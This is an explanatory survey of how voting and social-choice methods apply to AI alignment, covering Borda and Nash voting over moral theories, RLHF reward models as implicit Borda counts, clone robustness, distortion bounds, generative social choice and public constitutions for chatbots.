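Gustafsson, in *Second Thoughts About My Favourite Theory*, argues that several methods that avoid comparing theories' scores, including Borda and variance voting, can lead to a series of choices that is worse by every theory's standards than the opposite choices. Suppose a robot using Borda has equal credence in three theories and faces three yes-or-no decisions. Each time, saying yes gains one point by the standards of two theories and loses three by the standards of the other, and the losing theory is different each time. Borda picks yes every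 time, by two votes to one. By each theory's standards, the three choices together gain two points and lose three, so the robot should have said no throughout. This is a serious objection for AI systems, which may make thousands of decisions.

### Credences that depend on the situation

The schemes described so far give a theory the same credence in every situation. Szabo and Modgil (2025) argue in *Accounting for Context* that this is a mistake because some theories are harder to apply than others. Their example is FROBO, a small firefighting robot in a burning hospital, in a country under military blockade. One room contains scarce insulin that could save many people if the blockade continues, and another contains an unconscious patient. FROBO can deal with only one fire. A rule such as "help anyone in immediate danger" is easy to follow, but judging the value of the insulin requires a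 forecast about the blockade, and FROBO has little time or computing power to make one.

Szabo and Modgil therefore adjust the credences separately for each option. Suppose utilitarianism starts at 60% and deontology at 40%. FROBO's utilitarian estimate for the left room is unreliable, so the system multiplies that credence by 0.1, which lowers it to 6% while deontology stays at 40%. Rescaled to add up to 100%, these become 13% and 87%. For the right room, both theories are reliable and keep their original credences.

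This can make the system choose an option that every theory considers worse. In a second version, FROBO's computing power is even more limited, and the theories are two kinds of utilitarianism. One always calculates consequences, while the other follows rules, including one to save lives wherever possible, and calculates only when no rule applies.

| | Credence for left | Score for left | Credence for right | Score for right |
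|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always calculates | 60% | 1 | 13% | 0 |
| Follows rules first | 40% | 4 | 87% | 3 |
| Weighted total | | 2.2 | | 2.61 |

Both theories score the left room one point higher, but the right room wins because the theories are weighted differently for each room. Judging the left room requires unreliable calculations under both theories, so their credences there stay at 60% and 40%. The second theory has a reliable rule for the right room, so it gets most of the weight there. It also scores everything higher than the first theory does, so the extra weight lifts the right room's total above the left room's.

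Szabo and Modgil compare this to Simpson's paradox, in which a pattern that holds within every group reverses in the combined figures. They think it shows the limits of methods that ignore context, and don't consider it a defect. But the reversal depends on where the second theory's scale starts. If we subtract 3 from both of its scores, the theory still favours the left room by one point, but the left room now wins 1 to 0. With fixed credences, subtracting a constant from all of a theory's scores never changes the winner. Credences that vary by option therefore require the theories to share a zero point as well as a unit.

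A designer could instead account for the bad forecast within each theory. If FROBO can't tell whether the blockade will last, a utilitarian should expect less benefit from saving the insulin. If every theory still favours the left room after that correction, FROBO will never choose the right room while its credences are fixed. But working out how far to trust a forecast also takes time, which FROBO doesn't have. Szabo and Modgil don't claim that people adjust their credences as the paper describes, or that machines should.

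### Who sets the credences

Small changes in the credences can have large effects. Under Nash voting, raising the credence in utilitarianism from 49% to 51% can change the decision from doing nothing to pushing a man in front of a trolley. Ecoffet and Lehman suggest that designers could set the credences from their own beliefs or by surveying the people affected. Szabo and Modgil treat a theory's credence as the share of people who endorse it.

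Letting people vote on the credences would answer the complaint that a few designers are imposing their own philosophy. But the credences would then measure how popular each theory is rather than how likely it is to be true. A 60% vote for utilitarianism is evidence for it only if people are good judges of moral theories. Someone who defends voting as a fair procedure doesn't need this assumption, but then the credences are ordinary vote shares, which raise the usual questions about who may vote and how to count the votes.

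For example, voters could exaggerate their credences to pull the average towards their own view. Taking the median instead would prevent this with only two theories, because each voter would then name a single number, but not in general with more.

People may also find the question hard to answer. A volunteer at 412 Food Rescue can say which of two pantries should get the bread, but may have no idea how much credence to give deontology. The name of a theory also doesn't specify how it scores each action. In the trolley experiments, pushing a man scored −4 under deontology and diverting the trolley scored −1, so anyone who voted for deontology would also have been voting for those numbers. Designers could show people what different credences imply in sample cases and let them adjust the credences until the decisions look acceptable. But people who do this are judging cases again, and the theories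 mainly extend their judgements to new cases.

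## Training on human feedback as a form of voting

Reinforcement learning from human feedback already uses people's judgements to shape language models, on a far larger scale than any of the systems above. When labelers disagree, the procedure that fits the reward model to their comparisons determines how much each side counts. It therefore works as a voting rule, though developers usually think of it as a statistical method for estimating what people want.

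### How many answers become one score

In *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026) describe the usual procedure. Labelers compare responses to the same prompt, and the reward model gives each response *y* a score *r*(*y*). Under the Bradley-Terry model, the share of labelers who prefer *y* to *z* should be

σ(*r*(*y*) − *r*(*z*)), where σ(*t*) = 1/(1 + e^−*t*).

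If two responses have equal scores, the predicted share for each is 50%, and if one scores a point higher, its predicted share is 73%. Training finds the scores that make the recorded answers most probable. It doesn't take into account who gave each answer, so a hundred answers from one person count the same as one answer each from a hundred people.

The developers then train the language model to produce responses with high scores, with a penalty for moving too far from its original behaviour. Ideally, the new probability of a response is proportional to its old probability times e^(*k*·*r*(*y*)), where *k* is larger when the penalty is weaker. If *k* is 10 and two responses were equally likely before training, one that scores 0.3 higher becomes about 20 times as likely as the other. Small errors in the scores can therefore have large effects on what users see.

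### Why the scores follow the Borda count

Halpern and colleagues state a theorem about an idealised version of this training. It assumes that, for a single prompt, the developers know exactly what share of labelers prefers each response to each of the others, and that the reward model can give every response any score. Under these assumptions, Bradley-Terry training ranks the responses by their Borda scores. A response's Borda score here is the probability that a random labeler prefers it to a random response from the comparison set, counting a response as tied with itself.

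The proof is short. At the best fit, a tiny change to any one score cannot improve the result. Setting the derivative with respect to *r*(*y*) to zero gives

average over *z* of σ(*r*(*y*) − *r*(*z*)) = average over *z* of *P*(*y* over *z*),

where *P* is the true share of labelers. The right-hand side is the Borda score of *y*. The left-hand side is the win rate that the model predicts for *y*, which rises whenever *r*(*y*) rises. The same increasing function turns every response's score into its Borda score, so the two must put the responses in the same order.

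For example, in the five-voter election from the first section, three labelers rank the responses A, B, C and two rank them B, C, A. The last column comes from fitting a Bradley-Terry model to their answers.

| Comparison | Labelers who agree | Fitted model's prediction |
|---|---|---|
| A over B | 60% | 42% |
| A over C | 60% | 78% |
| B over C | 100% | 82% |

The model gets all three comparisons wrong but matches each response's total. A's two percentages add up to 120 in both columns, and B's add up to 140 (40 + 100 and 58 + 82). B gets the highest score, about 0.3 above A, although three of the five labelers prefer A.

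The key equation is much older than language models and appears in Ernst Zermelo's 1929 paper on tournament results. The kidney scores from the 289 online workers show the same effect. As in other elections, Borda favours responses that most people find acceptable. Halpern and colleagues note that critics think this gives bland responses an advantage over distinctive ones that some people love and others dislike.

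Some developers take a majority vote on each comparison first and train only on the winning answer. This produces the Copeland rule instead, because a response's win rate in the new data is the share of its majority contests that it wins. In the example, A would win, so this step changes which response the language model learns to give, even though it looks like data cleaning. A's score would grow without limit because A never loses a contest, but developers can prevent this by penalizing large scores, without changing the ranking.

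### Near-copies of a response

Suppose C is the same response as B except for one clumsy phrase. If the labelers compare only A and B, A wins three votes to two. Adding C gives A three more Borda points but gives B five, because all five labelers prefer B to C. B now wins 7 points to 6, although nobody has changed their mind about A and B.

Such clones are common in this kind of training because a language model often writes the same answer in many slightly different ways. The number of versions can affect the scores as if it were evidence about what people want, even though it may depend on how the developers generated the responses. Someone could also add copies deliberately.

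In *Clone-Robust AI Alignment*, Procaccia, Schiffer and Zhang (2025) prove that standard training does not meet the basic requirement that adding a close enough copy of a response should hardly change any score. They propose representing each response as a point in a space where similar texts lie close together, and weighting it by the share of the space closer to it than to any other response. Each comparison then counts in proportion to the product of the two responses' weights.

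In their example, the space is a square, and responses at three of its corners have weights of 0.375, 0.25 and 0.375. When they add a new response close to the third, the first two weights fall only slightly, to 0.34 and 0.24, and the third response and its near-copy share the remaining 0.42. MacAskill and colleagues used much the same idea for moral theories when they divided an option's size between its two versions.

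The guarantee assumes that people are almost evenly split between near-copies, which isn't true of B and C. With weights of ½ for A and ¼ each for B and C, B's weighted win rate is 57.5% and A's is 55%, so B still wins. The method works better when nobody can tell the copies apart. Suppose 60% of labelers prefer A to B, 60% prefer A to D, and 75% prefer B to D. A has the best average win rate. If the developers add an indistinguishable copy of D, B overtakes A under standard training, because B beats D more often than A does and that comparison now counts twice. If D and its copy split a single weight, A stays ahead.

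Procaccia and colleagues also tested the method on responses to the prompt "Describe Paris". A language model wrote the descriptions and simulated three types of labeler who valued food, art and romance differently. Under standard training, romance got the highest average score with the original data, but art did once extra near-copies were added. The weighted method gave roughly the same scores with both datasets. The researchers chose this case to illustrate the problem and say it doesn't show how common harmful near-copies are in practice. Developers who use the weights also have to decide how to measure similarity, and two responses with nearly the same words can give opposite advice.

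### When everyone agrees and the model doesn't

The Borda theorem assumes that each response's score can be set separately. A real reward model must also score responses it has never seen, so it calculates all scores from the same limited set of parameters. In *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback*, Ge, Halpern and colleagues (2024) study the simplest case, in which the score is a weighted sum of features. They prove that such a model can score one response above another even when every labeler prefers the second, which never happens under Borda itself.

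An example based on their proof uses two features, detail and warmth. Two thirds of the labelers value both equally. The rest want as little detail as possible and don't care about warmth.

| Response | Detail | Warmth | Model's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| *a* | 3 | 2 | 1.41 |
| *b* | 2 | 2 | 0.94 |
| *c* | 1 | 1 | 0.47 |
| *d* | 0.9 | 1.2 | 0.42 |

Suppose the labelers compare only *a*, *b* and *c*. The larger group ranks them in that order and the smaller group in reverse. The scores that best fit these answers are equally spaced. Detail also falls by one from *a* to *b* and from *b* to *c*, so the model can produce exactly these scores with a weight of 0.47 on detail and zero on warmth. It then scores *d* below *c*, but both groups prefer *d* to *c*. The larger group prefers *d* because its extra warmth outweighs the lost detail, and the smaller group prefers it because it has less detail.

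In this example the labelers never compared *c* and *d*, but including that comparison would not necessarily help. Ge and colleagues add a near-copy of each of the three responses and show that if the copies are close enough, the weights hardly change. Getting a comparison between two similar responses wrong adds very little to the model's loss, and correcting the error would worsen the fit on comparisons between very different responses.

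More flexible reward models don't necessarily solve the problem. *Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules* (Hollender and Kraiczy, 2026) proves that the problem can still occur when the score is a polynomial of any fixed degree or comes from a small neural network with one hidden layer. The paper also shows that a weighted sum respects unanimous preferences if the comparisons cover every direction of difference equally and the differences all have the same size. In the example, this would mean also asking about responses that differ only in warmth. Real data won't meet this condition exactly, but the result suggests that developers should choose comparisons deliberately instead of using whatever responses the model happens to produce.

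Ge and colleagues instead propose a version of the Copeland rule that never ranks a response above one that everybody prefers to it. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) explains that the rule fills the ranking from the top, each time adding the remaining response with the highest Copeland score that still leaves a ranking some set of feature weights can produce. If the majority preferences between pairs of responses form a ranking that a weighted sum of features can produce, the rule returns that ranking. The number of checks grows with the square of the number of responses, which makes the rule impractical for millions of them. *Axiom Satisfiability of Linear Rewards in Alignment* (2026) reports an algorithm that violates unanimous and majority preferences less often than a Bradley-Terry model with a weighted sum, but leaves open how to run it efficiently on large sets.

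Hollender and Kraiczy argue that the problem matters even though large groups of labelers are rarely unanimous, because the "voters" can also be a few principles, such as helpfulness and harmlessness. A response could then get a higher reward than one that is both more helpful and less harmful. All of this theory assumes that the features stay fixed, but developers often train them along with the weights.

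### How much welfare a vote can lose

Even a perfect count of people's preferences leaves out how strong those preferences are. In *Distortion of AI Alignment*, Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025) measure how much average utility can be lost as a result. They assume that each user gets a utility between 0 and 1 from each response. A method's distortion is the worst-case ratio of the highest possible average utility to the average utility the method achieves. A distortion of 2 means that the method always achieves at least half of the highest possible average utility.

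The model assumes that people choose more consistently when more is at stake. A user prefers *x* to *y* with probability σ(η(*u*(*x*) − *u*(*y*))), where *u* is the user's utility and η measures consistency. If η is about 4.6, someone choosing between their best and worst possible responses picks the worse one 1% of the time.

Suppose 18% of users get a utility of 1 from response *x* and nothing from *y*, while the other 82% get 0.1 from *y* and nothing from *x*. The minority almost always chooses *x*, and the majority chooses *y* about 61% of the time. Overall, *y* wins 50.4% of comparisons, so a system that picks the winner gives everyone *y*, even though its average utility is 0.082, compared with 0.18 for *x*. This happens because the most a minority user can do is choose *x* every time, although *x* is worth ten times as much to them as *y* is to a majority user.

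Gölz and colleagues prove that if each user answers only one comparison, no method can guarantee a distortion below

(η/2)·(1 + e^−η)/(1 − e^−η),

which is about 2.34 when η is 4.6. They also proved that Borda's distortion is at most the square of this number, about 5.5. Alipour and Goyal (2026), in *Utilitarian Distortion Under Probabilistic Voting*, lowered the limit for Borda to twice the number, about 4.7, and proved the same limit for Copeland. Both limits hold for any number of options. Plurality can do much worse, with a distortion of nearly 50 when there are a hundred options. The worst case for a random dictatorship grows in proportion to the number of options, because each voter's favourite may be useless to everyone else.

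These results are fairly reassuring about Borda, since older research found no limit on its distortion under the assumption that people always choose the option they like more. Inconsistent answers help because they reveal weak preferences. But this works only if people waver because they care little. People who waver because both sides matter to them count for less than they should, as with the averaged weights in the Moral Machine system.

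The guarantee for Borda also fails once the training penalty keeps the language model close to its original behaviour. In one of Gölz and colleagues' examples, nearly every comparison includes a response *c* that most people like but the language model can hardly produce. The scores of the other two responses, *a* and *b*, therefore depend mainly on how often they beat *c*. Because a tiny minority loves *b*, *b* beats *c* slightly more often than *a* does and gets the higher score. Training then makes the model give *b* almost every time, although the majority prefers *a*. The distortion in such cases can grow exponentially with η. It is not yet known whether the distortion stays small when responses are as common in the comparisons as in the model's own output.

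### Comparing whole models instead of scoring responses

In Nash learning from human feedback, developers train a model to predict which of two responses people would prefer, instead of giving each response a single score. They then look for a language model whose responses would be preferred at least half the time, on average, over those of any other language model. Such a model is an equilibrium strategy in a game where two language models compete to give the preferred response. In practice, developers approach this equilibrium by training a model against versions of itself.

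For a single prompt with a fixed list of responses and no penalty, the result is an older voting rule called maximal lotteries. If one response beats every other by majority vote, the system always gives that response. In the five-voter election it gives A, whether or not C is an option. In Condorcet's cycle it gives each of the three responses a third of the time, whereas scoring each response would either rank them or tie them.

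Gölz and colleagues prove that Nash learning has the lowest distortion that any method can guarantee from one comparison per user, about 2.34 in the example above. This holds even when the language model must stay close to its original behaviour. Adding exact copies of a response doesn't change the outcome of Nash learning, but Halpern and colleagues note that adding near-copies can, however close they are.

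With only two responses and no penalty, Nash learning is simple majority rule, so the response the minority prefers is never chosen. It also does not favor compromises, as its choice of A in the five-voter election shows. Its lower distortion is a reason to prefer it only if one wants high average utility and accepts the assumption about how people choose.

### Training as a random choice of labeler

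In *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment*, Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues (2026) examine how a trained model's choices affect each person. They assume that everyone's utility is a weighted sum of the same features and that the model chooses between two responses to each question. A model's impact is a list with one number per feature, showing how much its choices favour that feature compared with choosing at random. If one response is always one unit warmer and the model picks it 80% of the time, the impact on warmth is 0.8 − 0.5 = 0.3. Compared with random choice, a person with a weight of 2 on warmth gains 0.6, and a person with a weight of −1 loses 0.3.

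Standard training provably has the same impact as a much simpler procedure: answering each question by copying the choice of a randomly picked labeler. This holds on average over all the questions, not for each one, and it requires users to ask the same mix of questions that the labelers answered. If the labelers are perfectly consistent and each has the same chance of selection on every question, the procedure is a random dictatorship, so no labeler can gain by lying.

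This is consistent with the Borda theorem, even though a random dictatorship and a Borda count often choose differently, because the outcome depends on how strongly the developers optimise the scores. Suppose 70% of labelers prefer one response and 30% another, and the two were equally likely before training. If *k* is 1, the language model gives the majority's response 70% of the time, just as a randomly chosen labeler would. If *k* is 10, it does so more than 99.9% of the time. Training with the same reward model can therefore split the responses between the two groups' preferences or make nearly all of them match the majority's, depending on a setting that developers may choose for purely technical reasons.

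Because each person's gain is a simple sum, the designer can also set limits on harm. Wojtowicz and colleagues find the model with the highest average welfare among those that leave nobody below a chosen minimum, such as the welfare they would get from random choices. This amounts to giving extra weight to the people who would otherwise fall below the minimum.

They tried this on data about kidneys, food donations, self-driving cars and language-model responses. In the language-model data, which had 2,387 labelers, standard training, a random dictatorship and the model with the highest average welfare each left some people worse off than random choices would have. Setting a minimum level of welfare protected these people but lowered the average, and a small number of people accounted for most of the drop. The random dictatorship lost only a limited part of the possible welfare in all four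 datasets, although in theory its loss can be arbitrarily large.

The calculations estimate how much people care from how consistently they answer, so here too a minimum may not protect someone who cares deeply but hesitates.

### Is the disagreement just noise?

A defender of standard training can argue that labelers mostly want the same thing and that conflicting answers are mostly mistakes. This is true of many tasks, and Halpern and colleagues note that the method has worked well where labelers largely agree. If one set of scores explains everyone's answers apart from random error, and the reward model can express those scores, training on enough data will recover them. Clones then do no harm, and the response with the highest score is also the best one for users. Requests for help with a spreadsheet probably come close to meeting these conditions.

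The kidney surveys partly support the reply, even on moral questions. In one survey, models of two different people agreed nearly as often as two models of the same person, so much of the apparent disagreement between people may be inconsistency within each person. In the data on language-model responses, however, Wojtowicz and colleagues found that people often wanted opposite things, and more data of the same kind would not remove that conflict.

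Pooled answers can't show whether people disagree because they make mistakes or because they have different preferences. If 60% of answers favour A, everyone may prefer A but make many mistakes, in which case the model should always give A. Or 60% of people may firmly prefer A and 40% firmly prefer B, in which case always giving A ignores a large minority. Procaccia and colleagues prove that with just two kinds of labeler, no method can reliably recover the average of their scores from pooled comparisons, no matter how many comparisons are collected.

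A developer can learn more about why labelers disagree by asking several labelers some of the same questions, and asking each labeler those questions twice. If people repeat their own answers but contradict one another, the disagreement is probably about values. Keeping only the majority's answer to each question would discard the evidence needed for this check.

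## Voting on open-ended text and on rules of conduct

The food rescue system chooses from a known list of recipients, but a chatbot answering a question about abortion has too many possible replies for anyone to list, let alone rank. No fixed set of features captures how those replies differ. They may also affect nearly everyone, since they can influence people who never use the chatbot.

Conitzer, Freedman and colleagues (2024), in *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback*, ask who should give input on such systems, what form the input should take and how to combine it. Someone must first define the options. They could be the possible replies to one prompt or, since a chatbot need not always give the same answer, different mixtures of replies. They could even be all possible settings of the neural network, but no voter could compare those.

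### Who answers, in what form, and where the vote happens

Many projects have recruited labelers through online job platforms. Conitzer and colleagues suggest borrowing the methods used to choose citizens' assemblies, whose members together resemble the whole population. Alternatively, the people affected could elect representatives or give their vote to someone they trust, who could pass it on to someone else.

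People's input should be easy to give, reveal something about their values and be usable in training. Asking them to sort replies alphabetically, for example, would produce usable data with little effort but reveal nothing about their values. Free-text comments are revealing and easy to write but hard to train on, and Conitzer and colleagues suggest that a language model could turn them into ratings. They also warn that designers who "correct" people's answers for supposed irrationality could abuse this to remove answers they find inconvenient.

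A vote could then take place at several points:

- Before training, a jury ranks replies to the same prompt, a voting rule merges the rankings, and the reward model learns from the result.
- During training, a model predicts how each member of a representative sample would rate a reply, and the system combines the predicted ratings.
- When someone uses the chatbot, it drafts several replies and simulated voters pick one.

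Simulating a vote on every reply would be virtual democracy applied to text. With ten drafts and 100 simulated voters, each reply would require 1,000 predictions.

Groups that disagree could also have separate AI systems. Conitzer and colleagues note that this may divide people unnecessarily, that a national government may need a single system for everyone, and that systems with different goals could conflict.

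### Letting a language model write the options

In the designs above, people or simulated voters judge replies that already exist. Fish, Gölz and colleagues (2023), in *Generative Social Choice*, look for the best statements among all those that anyone could write. Their process turns a large number of free-text opinions into a short list of statements, called a slate, that represents the participants in proportion to their numbers. It sends two kinds of query to a language model:

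- A discriminative query asks how highly a particular participant would rate a particular statement, given what that participant has written.
- A generative query asks for a statement that suits part of a group. For a group and a number *r*, the ideal answer is the statement whose *r*-th highest rating in the group is as high as possible.

If *r* is 1, the generative query returns a statement that fits one person perfectly, even if everyone else hates it. If *r* is the size of the whole group, it returns the statement that the least satisfied member likes best. For 100 participants and a slate of five statements, the process works as follows:

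1. Ask for the statement whose 20th-highest rating among the remaining participants is as high as possible.
2. Predict how every remaining participant would rate it, assign it to the 20 who like it most, and set those 20 aside.
3. Repeat with the remaining participants until all five statements have 20 people each.

Fish and colleagues prove that, if the queries return perfect answers, the slate satisfies an axiom they call balanced justified representation. The axiom requires each statement to represent an equal share of the participants, here 20. It also rules out any group of 20 or more people who would all give some other statement at least a certain rating, such as "excellent", but all rate their assigned statement below that level. The other statement can be any possible statement, including one nobody has thought of.

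To see why, suppose there were such a group, and consider the first round in which the process set aside one of its members. The whole group was still present at the start of that round, so at least 20 people rated some statement "excellent" or better. The process therefore chose a statement whose 20th-highest rating was at least "excellent", and all 20 people it set aside rated the statement that highly. One of them belonged to the supposedly neglected group, which is a contradiction.

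The guarantee is weaker than it may sound, because the axiom requires only that one member of a group get a statement they rate highly enough, even if the other 19 get statements they rate much lower.

### A trial on abortion

Fish and colleagues tested the process in August 2024 with the language model GPT-4o. They asked 100 US residents to write about abortion and to rate how well five example statements captured their views, from 0 ("very poorly") to 6 ("exceptionally"). When they hid one rating and asked the model to predict it, the prediction was off by 0.93 points on average.

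GPT-4o was less successful at the generative query. It wrote good statements for a given set of people, but struggled to work out which people could agree on a statement. The researchers therefore used a clustering algorithm to group like-minded participants, had the model write a statement for each group, and kept the statement with the best predicted ratings.

A new sample of 100 US residents then rated the resulting slate and a second slate that GPT-4o had written in one step from all the participants' texts. For each slate, the researchers matched 20 people to each statement to maximize the average rating.

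| How people rated their assigned statement | Slate from the full process | Slate written in one step |
|---|---|---|
| "Exceptionally" | 54 | 50 |
| "Excellently" | 30 | 28 |
| Below "well" | 1 | 3 |
| Average rating, 0 to 6 | 5.31 | 5.15 |
| Largest neglected group found (20 would violate the axiom) | 5 | 9 |

Participants gave the ten statements an average rating of only 2.74, so generosity alone doesn't explain the high ratings. However, the simple prompt did almost as well as the full process. The search for neglected groups also covered only the five statements on the other slate, so it can't confirm that either slate satisfies the axiom.

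Three of the five statements favoured abortion rights, one opposed abortion, and one expressed discomfort with it but wanted it to be legal in cases of special hardship. A chatbot could present these statements to someone who asks what people think about abortion, but they don't determine whether it should help a user find a clinic. To produce a single answer, a system could look for common ground instead. Fish and colleagues describe a system by Tessler and colleagues (2024) that writes candidate consensus statements and picks one with a voting rule. Participants preferred its statements to those of human mediators.

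### Word limits and wrong predictions

Boehmer, Fish and Procaccia (2025), in *Generative Social Choice*, replace the fixed number of statements in a slate with a word limit. If nine people hold one view and one person holds the opposite view, a slate that gives each view one sentence is misleading. Under the word limit, the nine control 90% of the words.

They also work out how much the guarantee weakens when queries return imperfect answers. Suppose every predicted rating is within β points of the true one, and each generated statement falls up to δ points short of the query's target. The process then rules out neglected groups only if their members lose more than 2β + δ points, and no process using these queries can guarantee a smaller loss. If some predictions on the abortion scale were wrong by two points, a group could be four points worse off without violating the weakened guarantee.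 The scale covers only six points, so the guarantee would be very weak, though the results may be better in practice.

Boehmer and colleagues tested their version on three sets of 80 drug reviews and on comments from 41 people about improving Bowling Green, Kentucky. It scored higher than four simpler methods on all four datasets, and 14 of the 16 differences were statistically significant at the 5% level. On reviews of an obesity drug, it averaged 3.39 on a scale from 1 to 6, while a slate that GPT-4o wrote without seeing any reviews averaged 3.15.

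GPT-4o produced these scores, not reviewers or residents, and it used a different method from the one that predicted ratings when the slates were built. The two methods' ratings were only weakly correlated, so at least one method must be a poor substitute for asking people. Boehmer and colleagues say that their work should at most inform political decisions, not automate them.

### Voting on principles instead of replies

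People could also vote on general rules for a chatbot. In constitutional AI, a training method developed by Anthropic, the developers write a list of principles, called a constitution. A language model repeatedly revises its own replies to fit principles from the list. A model also estimates which of two replies better fits some of the principles, and these estimates become training data for the reward model. The principles replace many of the human comparisons, but someone still has to choose them.

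In *Collective Constitutional AI* (2024), Huang, Siddarth and colleagues had members of the public help choose the written principles for a model's behaviour. Anthropic ran the project jointly with the Collective Intelligence Project, a nonprofit that studies public input into technology. The nonprofit saw written principles as a direct way for the public to steer how a model behaves.

According to Anthropic's *Public constitution from the Collective Constitutional AI public input process* (2023), the organisers asked roughly 1,000 Americans to "Help us pick rules for our AI Chatbot!" They wanted a sample that broadly matched US adults in age, gender, income and location. Participants used Polis, an online platform, to vote on proposed rules or add their own. Polis combines votes into a report that highlights statements representing different views.

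Anthropic's *Collective Constitutional AI* says the public's preferences matched the company's own constitution on some matters and differed on others. Anthropic then trained a model on the public constitution. Huang and colleagues found that this model showed less bias than a baseline across nine social dimensions and performed equally well on other tasks. This suggests that a developer can use a public constitution without making the model less capable. But a bias test doesn't measure whether the people who voted would agree with the model's replies.

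*Shaping artificial intelligence through collective intelligence* describes OpenAI's decision to pay outside teams to try different democratic processes for governing AI behaviour. OpenAI asked, among other questions, how far an assistant like ChatGPT should adapt to each user's tastes. The programme funded Fish and colleagues, who used an earlier version of their process to summarise hundreds of participants' views on that question in five statements, but OpenAI still had to decide how its chatbot would behave.

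### Principles and cases can give opposite results

A vote on principles can contradict a vote on the cases they cover. Conitzer and colleagues mention that naively combining judgements can produce logically inconsistent conclusions. Suppose three voters agree that a chatbot should describe the lethal dose of a common drug only if adults have a right to such information and the risk of misuse is acceptable.

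| Voter | Adults have a right to it | The risk is acceptable | The chatbot should answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | yes | yes | yes |
| 2 | yes | no | no |
| 3 | no | yes | no |
| Majority | yes | yes | no |

If the designers put the two general questions to a vote and apply the results, the chatbot gives the information, although two of the three voters think it shouldn't. Each voter's views are consistent. Voting on principles instead of cases may therefore change the outcome, even if everyone interprets the principles the same way.

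Writing an AI's constitution by public vote also requires a rule for choosing which principles to include. Bachmann, Boehmer and colleagues (2026), in *AI of the People, by the People, for the People*, treat this as an election with several winners, in which the candidates are values and the winners form the constitution. They note that the process used by Huang and colleagues has no formal guarantees. Suppose 60 voters approve five rules about free expression, 40 approve five rules about avoiding harm, and the constitution has room for five. Picking the rules with the most votes gives the majority all five places, while a proportional method gives it three and the minority two. The proportional constitution is fairer in the sense that it represents both groups, but its rules are more likely to conflict, and the votes don't determine which rule prevails in a conflict.

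### When a sample can speak for everyone

About 1,000 Americans can vote on only a small part of the issues a chatbot will face. *Representative Social Choice* (Qiu, 2024) describes a system that must generalise from samples of both people and issues. Each data point is a randomly chosen person's view on a randomly chosen issue. The system picks the available policy that agrees with the most sampled views, and Qiu asks how well this policy would suit the whole population on all issues.

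The answer depends on how flexible the available policies are. For yes-or-no issues, Qiu measures flexibility by the VC dimension, the largest number of issues on which the policies can produce every combination of answers. Suppose a chatbot has a single caution setting and refuses every request above a certain level of risk. The possible settings have a VC dimension of 1, because none of them refuses the safer of two requests and answers the riskier one. If the designers can instead choose a separate setting for each of 100 topics, the dimension is 100. A more flexible set of policies is more likely to contain one that fits the sample by chance but suits the population badly.

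For a VC dimension *V*, Qiu proves that the following number of sampled views is enough:

(*c*/ε²) · *V* · (log *V* + log(1/ε) + log(1/δ)).

Here ε is the acceptable error, δ is the chance of exceeding it, and *c* is a constant. By this formula, with an error of five percentage points and a 5% chance of exceeding it, the chatbot with 100 separate choices needs nearly 180 times as many views as the one with a single setting. With the number of views the formula gives, the rate at which the system's policy agrees with people's views is at most 2ε below that of the best available policy.

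This guarantee concerns the average over all issues. If medical emergencies make up 1% of the issues, a policy can get every one of them wrong and lose only one percentage point. Designers can give important issues more weight in the formula, and participants have some influence over which issues those are if they can propose their own rules, as in Polis. The guarantee also applies only to the population the sample comes from, so it can't show that rules chosen by Americans suit users in Brazil or Japan.

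Sampling doesn't remove the older problems of voting either. Qiu proves that a version of Arrow's theorem holds for systems that use only a sample, when issues have three or more possible outcomes and any combination of decisions is allowed.

Fish and colleagues need samples for a more practical reason, since a language model can't process the texts of a whole country in one query. They prove that a random sample of participants is enough for each generative query if people's preferences have a finite VC dimension, defined in a similar way. The required sample doesn't grow with the population, but it grows with at least the fourth power of the number of statements, so a slate of ten needs a sample at least 16 times as large as a slate of five does. Without such structure, the number of queries needed can grow exponentially. The populations that cause this are contrived, since every small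 group has its own statement, which nobody outside the group likes.

### Voting throughout development

A public constitution affects only one stage of building an AI system. Bachmann and colleagues (May 2026) say a small number of people still typically make the important design choices. They propose involving affected people in decisions at every stage, and they match many of these decisions to known types of voting problems.

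| Decision | What people would choose | Suggested method |
|---|---|---|
| Whether to allow a use | Tests the system must pass, and the passing scores | Elect a set of tests, then take the median of the proposed scores |
| Training data | The share of each type of data | Combine everyone's preferred shares |
| Design of the model | One of several workable designs | Hold a vote, or let groups veto designs they find unacceptable |
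| Training on values | The principles in the constitution | Hold an election with several winners |
| Behaviour in use | Principles and sources of information | Decide in advance, since complex votes usually take too long |

They also suggest testing the finished system as if it were a voting rule. Its inputs are a user's prompt and the stated preferences of every stakeholder, and its output is a reply. In their example, a chatbot advises school students about university courses, and the stakeholders include parents' associations, education authorities and the universities. The participation axiom requires that nobody gets a worse result by stating their preferences than by staying silent. An auditor could run many test prompts with and without one university's preferences and count how often the university would prefer the reply produced without them.

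A chatbot that ignores everyone's input would pass this test, because nobody's input would ever make a reply worse. The auditor would also need other tests, such as checking whether the chatbot gives a reply when everyone prefers another it could have given. Bachmann and colleagues also expect a model to infer which reply each party prefers from a short statement of that party's preferences, so an apparent violation might be a mistake by that model.

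Bachmann and colleagues present a framework but do not try it on a real system. They leave open who counts as having a stake, how much weight each group should get, and how people without technical knowledge could make informed choices about training. They leave the developer out of the electorate because the developer ultimately decides how the system works. The framework's tests could show that a company had ignored the public, but something else, such as a law, would have to make the company listen.

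### Who interprets the principles

Critics can object that a vote on principles leaves the hard choices to whoever interprets the principles. Nearly everyone on the food rescue panel might have voted for "give priority to recipients in need" without agreeing on how many extra miles drivers should travel to reach them, and whoever sets that number decides where the food goes. In constitutional AI, a language model makes such choices whenever it estimates which of two replies fits a principle better.

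Voting can make the problem worse because vague principles are easy to support. Someone who wants a chatbot to refuse political questions and someone who wants it to answer them fully can both vote for "be responsible". A more specific rule would lose one of those votes. Fish and colleagues avoid a related problem in their axiom by treating each statement as a complete viewpoint. Letting statements cover separate aspects of a view would have produced slates of vague, inoffensive statements.

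Defenders can point out that parliaments also pass vague laws and leave judges to apply them. But judges publish their reasons, and people can appeal their rulings. A language model that compares two replies during training produces only a probability, which the voters have no way to challenge. The comparison with law therefore supports adding similar safeguards.

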